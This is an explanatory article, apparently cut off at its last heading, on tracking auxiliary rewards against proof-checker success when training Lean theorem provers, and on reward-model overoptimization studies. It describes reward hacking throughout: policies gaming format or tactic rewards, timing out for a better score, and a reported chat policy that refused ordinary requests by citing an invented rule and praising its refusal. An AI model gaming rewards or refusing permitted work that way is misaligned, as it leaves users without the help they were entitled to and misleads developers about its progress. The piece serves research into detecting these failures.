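# Tracking auxiliary reward against kernel-verified success when training theorem provers

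## What is a prover rewarded for, and what does the kernel check?

A neural theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a program called a proof assistant can check every inference. Recent work mostly uses Lean, and some uses Isabelle or Coq. Mechanical checking makes reinforcement learning possible. The model attempts a theorem several times, the proof assistant checks each attempt, and a training update makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. On hard theorems the model may almost never produce a complete proof, which leaves little to learn from, so developers often add smaller rewards for things that seem to lead towards one, such as a well-formatted answer or a step that raises no error. These extra rewards can rise while the share of theorems proved stays flat. Developers can notice this by comparing the two over a training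 run, but they need to know exactly what each one measures.

### One theorem, from statement to verdict

This short example adapts one from Lean's own tutorial:

```lean
theorem test (s t : Prop) (hs : s) (ht : t) : s ∧ t ∧ s := by
  apply And.intro hs
  exact And.intro ht hs
```

The first line states that if two propositions s and t both hold, then "s and t and s" holds. It names the two assumptions hs and ht. The proof follows the word `by` and is written in tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. Lean displays what remains as a goal. `And.intro` combines proofs of A and B into a proof of "A and B", so the first tactic uses hs for the left half and leaves the goal "t and s". The second tactic proves that goal, and no goals remain.

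The kernel receives the proof term that the tactics produce, not the tactics themselves. As Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains, Lean parses the text into a syntax tree and then elaborates it, translating it into a much simpler core language. Elaboration includes running the tactics, which here produce the proof term `And.intro hs (And.intro ht hs)`. It also produces an error log and the info trees, a side table that records the state of the proof at each point. The kernel, a small type checker, then tests whether the term follows the rules of the core theory and has the stated theorem as its type. It does not search for a proof, and it either accepts or rejects the term. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message but not a wrong proof, because the kernel still has to check the term the tactic built.

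Now a failed attempt at the same theorem:

```lean
theorem test (s t : Prop) (hs : s) (ht : t) : s ∧ t ∧ s := by
  have h1 := hs
  have h2 := ht
  have h3 := And.intro h1 h2
  exact h3
```

Each of the three `have` lines records a true fact, and Lean elaborates them without errors, but none of them changes the goal. The last line fails because h3 is a proof of "s and t" and the goal is "s and t and s". The theorem remains unproved, even though three of the four tactics are free of errors.

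A tactic that runs without error means even less after an earlier error. In *have tactic error recovery*, a post on the Lean community's forum, van Doorn (2024) gave a case in which the proof inside a `have` line fails, Lean adds the claimed fact anyway, and the next tactic uses that fact without error. Lean also fills in unfinished proofs with an axiom, so what matters is whether a complete proof is accepted.

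### From verdicts to advantages

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a theorem, it produces proof attempts with certain probabilities. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), the reward for an attempt is 1 if it proves the theorem and 0 otherwise. This reward is verified success, and its average over attempts is the pass rate. Pass@k is the share of theorems that the policy proves at least once in k attempts.

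Many prover projects use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant to turn rewards into updates. The policy makes a group of attempts at one theorem, and GRPO scores each against the others. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give the standard formula for the advantage of attempt i, where r is the list of rewards in the group:

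*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Training makes every token of an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To limit the change, GRPO clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities and usually subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from a reference policy's.

In an invented example, a prover makes a group of four attempts at a theorem. Attempt A proves it, and B, C and D fail. Well-formatted answers also earn a bonus of 0.2, and only D is badly formatted.

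| Attempt | Verified success | Format bonus | Advantage from verified success alone | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | +1.73 | +1.71 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.85 |

With verified success alone, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.433, which gives A a value of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. Adding the bonus barely changes this value and only separates the tidy failures from the untidy one, which seems harmless.

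If the theorem is harder and A fails too, verified success is 0 for all four attempts and would produce no update on its own. But the rewards with the bonus are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Their mean is 0.15 and their standard deviation is 0.087, so A, B and C each get +0.58 and D gets −1.73. These are the same magnitudes as in the group where one attempt proved the theorem. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small bonus count as much as a large one would, and the whole update trains the policy on formatting. A policy that faces mostly theorems it cannot prove would get mostly this kind of update.

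Developers can avoid this problem. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean but skips the division, which would leave advantages of only +0.05 and −0.15 in the harder group. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps a group only if it contains both valid and invalid attempts, so a group with no proof drops out. Readers can therefore infer little from a nominal weight of 0.2 about how strongly a bonus affects the policy unless they also know the normalisation and filtering.

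### Rewards other than the verdict

Auxiliary reward, also called shaping reward, is any training reward other than verified success. The kinds in use differ in what they measure and in whether an attempt can earn the reward without proving the theorem. The second difference probably matters more for reading a training curve.

A format check can either gate the reward or earn a reward of its own. It is a gate in *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025), an open training recipe that the Numina project published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An answer must contain a block of reasoning followed by a block of Lean code, and a malformed answer scores zero even if its proof is valid. This gate cannot reward a failed proof, but the reward can rise early in training just because proofs that the kernel would have accepted all along begin to arrive in the required format. Ji and colleagues instead give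 format its own reward, of about 0.2 against 1.0 for the compile result. If a failed attempt can collect it, this arrangement rewards failed proofs for being well formatted. More elaborate format checks create more room for gaming. According to Numina, the larger Kimina-Prover, which *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) introduced, also has to include enough tactic blocks in its reasoning and match them to the final code. A policy could satisfy both requirements by padding the reasoning with snippets of the code it is about to submit.

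Tactic-level credit scores individual steps. In Kim and Yun's scheme, every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. This deals with van Doorn's case, because an error-free step after an error gets no credit. In the failed attempt above, the first three tactics would score −0.05 and the fourth −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average verified success from each score and add the result to the advantage at the tactic's first token. In a failed proof, a step before the first error therefore still counts against the policy, but less than the error does.

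This scheme could reward unproductive steps, and Kim and Yun give a real example. On a 2019 olympiad problem about an unknown function on the integers, their trained prover substituted nine pairs of numbers into the given equation, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a procedure for linear integer arithmetic that cannot handle an unknown function. The `omega` call received the heavier penalty, while the earlier steps counted as locally valid even though they had made no meaningful progress towards the goal. The scheme also gives zero for both outcome and tactics to an attempt that Lean cannot check within 15 seconds. Zero is more than −0.05, so in theory a policy that cannot prove a theorem scores slightly better by timing out than by failing quickly.

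A goal-reduction reward scores each tactic by how much it reduces the number of remaining goals. Ji and colleagues compute it as 1 minus the ratio of goals after to goals before, with a floor of zero. Closing one of two goals earns 0.5 and closing the last one earns 1, while splitting a goal in two earns nothing, even where splitting is the right move. The reward for a whole proof depends heavily on how these scores are combined. The two-tactic proof of `test` earns 0 and then 1. A five-tactic proof that splits each "and" and closes the pieces one at a time earns 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Summing the scores gives the longer proof twice the reward of the shorter one, while averaging them gives it slightly less. Ji and colleagues add this reward only to successful proofs, so it can affect the style of a proof, but failed attempts earn nothing from it.

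Without that condition, goal reduction could reward a prover for creating easy goals and then closing them. *QEDCartographer* (2024), which applies reinforcement learning to software verification, addresses this by assigning every open obligation a value between 0 and 1 and multiplying the values together. If a proof state has a value of 0.6 and the prover adds a trivial obligation with a value of 0.9, the state's value drops to 0.54. Discharging that obligation only returns the value to 0.6, so the prover gains no net reward from the two steps.

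Lemma credit rewards partial work more than the other kinds do. *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* describes a system that learns to break a theorem into lemmas, prove them, and assemble the result. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) calls this system ProD-RL and attributes it to Dong and colleagues (2024). Any correct and new lemma earns a positive reward, even if the model cannot prove the theorem. In one training run, lemmas the model had proposed itself made up 37.7% of the stored training examples. The risk is that the model accumulates lemmas that are true and new but useless. The proof assistant has checked all of these lemmas, so a reward can be fully machine-verified and still not measure whether the policy proves the theorem it was given.

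Some training rewards shorter proofs, because provers trained on correctness alone tend to write unnecessarily long ones. Gu and colleagues cite a Lean proof of a single 2025 olympiad problem that ran to 4,357 lines. Their model starts from a valid proof and tries to shorten it. Its reward is the fraction of tokens removed, or zero if the new version is invalid or longer, so cutting 100 tokens to 40 earns 0.6. Without the validity condition, an empty proof would earn the highest reward. Even with it, the reward could favour a short call to heavy automation that takes longer to check. If a prover earned this bonus on top of a reward for verified success, its total reward could rise for weeks while it shortened proofs of theorems it could already prove and proved no new ones.

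The last kind of reward comes from a second model trained to predict whether an attempt will succeed. No published prover appears to have been trained against such a model. The closest is QEDCartographer, which learns to estimate how much work a proof state still needs. Kim and Yun point out that building a step-by-step reward model usually requires a large dataset of steps marked right or wrong, and they know of none for Lean. A prover trained this way could be rewarded for features that raise the predicted chance of success without raising the actual chance, which is the failure that researchers have studied most closely in other domains.

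Extra reward leaves the best policies unchanged if it always equals the change in some potential, a number attached to each state, according to a theorem that Kim and Yun take from Ng and colleagues (1999). The ideal potential for a prover would be the probability that the proof so far can still become a valid one. Kim and Yun show that their fixed scores rise and fall in roughly the same order as that probability. They are right to disclaim any guarantee, because their construction computes a separate potential for each finished attempt. The same starting state therefore gets different values in different attempts, but the theorem requires one value per state.

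### When the two signals part

Researchers who experiment with reward models use "proxy" for the signal that training pushes up and "gold" for the measure people care about. In prover training, auxiliary reward is the proxy and verified success is the gold. Logs often show only their sum, which can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verified proof earns 1 and a well-formatted answer earns 0.2. Between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), the policy's pass rate stays at 30% while the share of well-formatted answers rises from 50% to 100%. Average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.50, even though the policy proves no more than before.

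If auxiliary reward rises and verified success does not, you cannot tell why from the two curves alone. The policy may be gaming the bonus by doing things that raise it but do not help prove theorems. It may instead have picked up a habit that will help later, or have improved on theorems that the pass rate does not cover.

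## What did experiments on reward-model overoptimization measure?

Plotting a proxy against a gold signal comes from research on chat assistants, and none of the experiments below trained a theorem prover. Nobody can write down a rule for what makes a chat answer good, so developers pay people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the assistant to raise the reward model's score. If they optimize the score too far, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, an effect known as overoptimization. Measuring this effect with human raters would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the raters.

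### A reward model in place of people

The gold signal was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following assistant. The policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the answer with the higher score always counted as preferred. A tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons were kept for validation, and the rest were used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy was then optimized against one proxy at a time, and both the proxy and the gold model scored its answers. Since the gold model's preferences define what counts as good in this set-up, any gap between the two scores comes from the proxy's failure to learn them.

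The experiments compared two ways of optimizing. Reinforcement learning, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), changes the policy. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The paper gives the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. Scores on single questions vary erratically like this, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

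The horizontal axis of those curves is the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. This formula gives an upper limit on the true divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a bound that depends on how probable each answer is. If a policy always gives the same answer, that bound is zero for every n.

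Reinforcement learning has no such formula for KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues measured it during training. Without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It also grew far larger than with best-of-n, by a factor of about ten according to *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on training language models. Equal KL divergence therefore doesn't mean equal optimization. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the proxy or gold score. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

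### One scale for both scores

A reward model's raw scores have no natural zero, because training uses only the differences between them. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. The proxies' training labels recorded which answer won but not how clearly, so the size of a proxy's score differences did not match the gold model's confidence. Gao and colleagues corrected this by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit graded preferences on a validation set. They made all these adjustments after the experiments. This cannot have affected best-of-n, because shifting and stretching the scores doesn't change which answer ranks highest, and they think it very unlikely to have affected reinforcement learning.

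An invented example shows why the step matters. Suppose the proxy score rises from 3 to 7 while the gold score rises from −1 to 0, and the proxy's scores are spread four times as widely as the gold model's. The raw gains differ by 3 points, but the proxy's gain of 4 is equivalent to 1 on the gold scale, the same as the gold score's gain.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, standardize differently. They measure every reward model's scores in standard deviations over one shared pool of answers, which the policies wrote before reinforcement learning. They then compute the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score does not back:

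1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

A ratio of 0 means the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, 1 means it did not rise, and anything above 1 means it fell. Wang and colleagues leave the ratio out when the proxy has gained less than 0.25 standard deviations, because dividing by a small number makes it unstable. In one run with a small chat model, the ratio rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, while the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Across their four combinations of policy and proxy family, the final ratio was between 0.41 and 0.66. The proxy-gold gap can therefore keep widening for hundreds of steps without the gold score falling, so a developer who waits for a fall would miss it.

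### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve if *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, is the measure of distance. The curve differs between the two methods:

Best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

*R* is the gold score, which starts at 0, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, *a* describes how fast optimization raises the gold score at first, and *b* describes how strongly it later lowers it.

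The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope *a* − 2*bd*. It peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gold score is *a*²/(4*b*). (A caption in the paper gives *a*/(2*b*) as the peak score, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.) With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The curve returns to zero at *d* = 5, or 25 nats, but getting there would take around 200 billion answers per prompt, too many to generate in practice.

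For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*. Setting it to zero gives log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where the gold score is *b* times *d*. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the peak is at *d* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or about 20 nats, and the gold score there is 1.79. The gains are gone at *d* = exp(2.5) = 12.2, or about 148 nats, which a long training run could reach. Stopping a little before or after the peak would barely lower the gold score, which stays within about 0.01 of its maximum between 16 and 25 nats.

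The exponential makes the peak's position very sensitive to *b*. If *b* drops from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves from 20 nats to 41. Small errors in the fit can therefore cause large errors in predicting where the gold score will start to fall.

Some secondary sources, such as the website AI Agent Knowledge Base, wrongly give the best-of-n formula for reinforcement learning as well. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, that formula puts the peak at 1.6 nats, while the correct one puts it at 20.

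The correct formula's slope becomes infinite as *d* approaches zero, so Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near the start of training. They tried replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*), which keeps the slope finite, but the new curve extrapolated much worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of *d*, but this needed a third constant, and the best fits had such small exponents that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

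The researchers tested the best-of-n formula more strictly than the reinforcement learning formula. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results at the larger values. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the full runs when they chose its form. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*.

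Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, while for reinforcement learning a single value of *a* fitted all sizes and *b* shrank as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

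The rise and fall also appears with newer models and with GRPO. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They trained three chat models against judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Most of these policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against. The gold judge's scores rose and then fell badly in every case, though larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. Giving the largest judge a written rubric for each prompt did not prevent the fall.

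Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) partly explain the best-of-n formula in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They consider a fixed pool of items and shift weight gradually towards those with high proxy scores. They prove that the gain in quality is approximately *A*√KL + *B*·KL when the KL divergence is small, which is the best-of-n form with *B* in place of −*b*. They also show that *A* is √2 times the covariance of proxy and gold scores, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, *A* is √2 times the correlation. The formula predicted gains in human ratings on items they had set aside, but only up to 0.10 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves run to 10. Choi and colleagues warn that a negative *B* means the gain is starting to level off and does not predict a later fall, so their proof explains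 the start of the curve but not the peak.

### Noise and falling scores

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its mildest version, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing worse than random error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. An answer with a very high proxy score is then probably good and probably lucky, so its gold score will tend to be lower than its proxy score. Gao and colleagues give the expected gold score of an answer whose proxy score is *p*:

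E[gold | proxy = *p*] = E[gold] + (*p* − E[gold] − E[noise]) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

This is exact if both the gold score and the noise follow a normal distribution. With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy are on average 1.6 points above average on the gold score. With a noise variance of 1, they are only 1 point above. More noise flattens the line, but it always slopes upwards. A merely noisy proxy would therefore produce a gold score that rises more slowly than the proxy score.

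Gao and colleagues attribute a falling gold score mainly to a different cause, extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They think this effect explains most of the *b* term and noise explains the shortfall in *a*. This division may be too neat. Under leogao's forum summary, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader doubted that such effects separate so cleanly, and the respondent conceded that outside the simple noise model the boundaries are "a bit blurry".

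The conclusion that noise alone cannot lower the gold score also depends on the kind of noise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. When the error has a heavy tail and the gold score does not, an answer with an enormous proxy score most likely has an enormous error and an ordinary gold score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if you accept only answers above a proxy-score threshold and keep raising it, their average gold score eventually returns to its starting value. With light-tailed, independent errors, the average rises without limit, provided the gold score has no upper bound. The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of the gold score.

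If the proxy's error is independent of quality, even heavy-tailed noise cannot make the accepted answers worse on average than the initial policy's, because a better answer is always at least as likely to be accepted as a worse one. If the gold score drops below its starting value, the proxy must be rewarding something that makes answers worse.

### What a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues left out of their main experiments the KL penalty, which developers often hope will prevent overoptimization. They then tested several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence would therefore have given the same gold score. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which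 widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Two policies with equal gold scores can therefore have different gaps, and you can't tell from the gap alone which policy is better.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. In replies under leogao's post, they explain that they call the penalty equivalent to early stopping only because the gold curves overlap, and that they are less confident in this than in their other findings. Some settings had not produced the effect, although it had reappeared in other environments. They guessed that the gap was larger because a penalized run needs more steps to travel the same KL distance, and the policy exploits the proxy somewhat more during those steps. Lambert writes in his textbook chapter *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization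 at a given KL distance, which Gao and colleagues did not observe.

More recent results don't settle the matter. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the gold score collapsed at every weight. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in their gold scores to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a weight of 0.001, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05. But the drops in their main runs ranged from 0.00 to 0.10 even though all used a weight of 0.005, so the comparison is weak evidence. It also fits the early-stopping account, since a stronger penalty may simply keep the policy from getting far enough for the gold score to fall.

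Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers now omit the penalty when a fixed rule computes the reward, because the penalty slows training. They warn that omitting it with a learned reward risks reward hacking, and they propose penalizing large gradients instead.

### How much optimization the data can support

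Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy has learned from *M* comparisons and the policy may move at most *K* nats from where it started, the achievable gain in gold score grows like

√min(log *M*, *K*)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Aouad and colleagues treat the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves *K* nats can then raise its average by at most σ√(2*K*), however good its information is. When σ is 1, this matches the leading term that Choi and colleagues derived for a perfect proxy. The data set the other limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about the rest, so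 a policy can at best pick the top answer among those 2*M*. The largest of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some combination of data, proxy and policy gets within a constant factor of these limits, even with noisy preferences.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and *M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, the authors ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted a straight line to ten of these peaks as a function of √log *M*. With noiseless labels, the line explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variance. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained 94.7% to 96.3%. The abstract's "97% to 99%" applies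 only to the noiseless labels.

These fits clearly rule out a gain proportional to *M* or √*M*, which explained only 57% and 80% in the main comparison. They are less decisive about whether log *M* needs a square root. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about as well without the root, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the square root fitted better for the two larger proxies.

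The practical advice is to let *K* grow in step with log *M*. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify only 2.3 more nats of divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by just 40%. The law describes the best gain that the data and the KL budget permit, but it has no term like Gao and colleagues' *b* for what a policy loses by optimizing too far. Aouad and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting stored answers according to their proxy scores, without training any policies, so the law still needs to be tested on real training runs.

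### When the gold model is wrong

All of these experiments except Choi and colleagues' use a learned model as the gold signal. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because the set-up measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model but misses any difference between the gold model and what people want.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem. Alongside judges that scored answers directly, they trained judges that reasoned before scoring. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also got increasingly high scores from the gold judge, with a sharp improvement after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers then read more than 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it had learned to refuse the user's request, cite an invented policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it replied that platform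 rules did not allow it to write text. The gold judge gave this answer a high score, even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target the trick. The same policy beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used a different model as judge. Because the proxy and gold scores had risen together, a plot of the two would not have revealed the problem.

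## Does the comparison carry over when the gold signal is a proof checker?

The comparison of proxy and gold carries over to provers, but the plots will look different. The gold judge that scored refusals highly was a language model, so a policy could learn its weaknesses. The kernel applies fixed rules, which removes most of that problem. Verified success is binary and often rare, and developers get it for every attempt and usually train on it. The auxiliary reward is often a fixed rule, whereas the chat experiments used a learned model. Nobody appears to have fitted the overoptimization formulas to a prover, and these differences are good reasons not to assume the chat curves apply.

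### A verdict on every attempt

Gao and colleagues needed a gold model to stand in for costly human raters, but prover developers already run the checker on every attempt. Kim and Yun, who trained provers, plot verified success and the tactic scores separately over training. Both curves describe the same attempts, so divergence is much easier to see than when someone has to pay for a separate evaluation.

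The proof checker's verdict depends on a time limit. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per attempt and got the worst results with 5, because Lean often needed longer even for relatively simple proofs. A logged pass rate is the share of attempts that Lean accepts within the limit, so a slower machine could lower it even if the policy hasn't changed.

When verified proofs are rare, it is harder to see the pass rate diverge from the auxiliary reward. Suppose a training step has 32 theorems, eight attempts at each and a pass rate of 2%. About five of the 256 attempts succeed, but chance alone could easily make that three or seven, so the logged rate varies between roughly 1% and 3%. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 10,000 attempts at each checkpoint. An auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 is much steadier, with a standard error of at most about 0.03 on the same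 256 attempts. A prover that starts at 2% also has only two percentage points to lose, so a complete collapse could look like a flat, noisy line at the bottom of the plot.

### The gold signal inside the reward

Gao and colleagues never trained their policies on the gold score, and more recent experiments often don't either. For example, *Better Call Reward* (2026) trains legal reasoning models on surface features of their answers. It logs a true reward for every answer but gives that reward zero weight in the update.

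Verified success is usually the main part of a prover's reward, which should make divergence less likely. If the auxiliary reward runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.2, a failed attempt can earn at most 0.2 and a verified proof earns at least 1. In any group that contains both, the update favours the proof.

But training on the sum also makes divergence easier to miss, because the total can rise while the pass rate falls. Here is an invented case with that weight of 0.2:

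| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Mean auxiliary reward | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Mean total reward | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Mean auxiliary reward on verified proofs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean auxiliary reward on failed attempts | 0.275 | 0.961 |

Someone watching only the total sees it improve by about a third. The rise in auxiliary reward adds 0.11 to the total, so the pass rate could have fallen to 9% before the total dropped below its starting value.

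The last two rows split the auxiliary reward by outcome. If *p* is the pass rate, the overall mean is

mean auxiliary reward = *p* × (mean on verified proofs) + (1 − *p*) × (mean on failed attempts)

At the start, verified proofs contribute 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the mean auxiliary reward of 0.40. The other 0.22 comes from the 80% of attempts that failed, which average 0.275 each. Later, verified proofs contribute 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162 of the mean reward of 0.95, and the other 0.788 comes from the 82% of attempts that failed, which average 0.961 each. All of the gain comes from failed attempts. They might still be getting closer to a proof, so the split alone does not establish gaming, but it does show that the failed attempts are the ones to inspect.

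The split needs no extra checking, since the checker has already labelled every attempt, but each auxiliary reward needs its own pair of curves. Ji and colleagues combine several rule-based scores, including one for how much automation the tactics use, and give each an adjustable weight. If a score is given only to successful proofs, as their goal-reduction score is, its mean on failed attempts is zero by design. Any rise in its overall mean then comes from proving more theorems or from proving them in a style that scores better.

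### Groups in which every attempt fails

Having verified success in the reward protects the policy only in groups where some attempt succeeds. If none does, attempt *i* earns just *w* × *a*ᵢ, where *w* is the weight and *a*ᵢ the auxiliary reward. The group's mean and standard deviation both contain the same factor *w*, so GRPO's advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*w a*ᵢ − *w* mean(*a*)) / (*w* std(*a*)) = (*a*ᵢ − mean(*a*)) / std(*a*)

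When every attempt in a group gets the same main reward, the auxiliary reward's weight *w* cancels out of the advantages, except for the effect of ε, a tiny constant that software usually adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, work out that the denominator becomes std(*a*) + ε/*w*, where *a* is the auxiliary reward. Their software sets ε to one millionth, so with a standard deviation of 0.5, a developer would have to cut the weight to two millionths to halve the advantages. If all the attempts also earn the same auxiliary reward, the advantages are zero.

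The table uses a hypothetical group of eight proof attempts to show how much a single success changes the difference in advantage between a well-formatted failure and a badly formatted one. Four attempts are well formatted and earn an auxiliary reward of 1, and the other four earn 0. In the second row, one of the well-formatted attempts is also a verified proof.

| | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
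| No attempt succeeds | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One attempt succeeds | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Cutting the weight to a tenth also cuts the pressure towards good formatting to about a tenth when there is one success, but has no effect when there are none. If a prover has several auxiliary rewards, only their common scale cancels. Their relative weights still matter, and the reward that varies most among the failures will dominate the update.

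Groups like this are common on hard theorems. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight attempts and a pass rate of 2%, that is 0.98⁸, or about 85% of groups. With a pass rate of 20%, it falls to about 17% of groups. These figures assume that all theorems are equally hard, and unequal difficulty raises them. Suppose the policy proves 4% of the theorems half the time and the rest never. The average pass rate is still 2%, but about 96% of groups contain no success.

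Training may not reduce this share quickly. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) counted such groups for models that solve ordinary maths problems with a checkable final answer. On a hard problem set, a 7-billion-parameter model got no reward at all on 79.2% of problems before training and 77.5% after one pass through the training data.

The weight also cancels in groups where every attempt succeeds, which happens with probability *p*^*G*. At a 90% pass rate, that is 43% of groups of eight. In these groups, the auxiliary reward affects only which successful attempts the update favours, so it is less of a worry. Without an auxiliary reward, these groups provide no learning signal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trained one policy under several imperfect checkers, an outcome-only reward saturated and gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps.

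### What the cancellation did in practice

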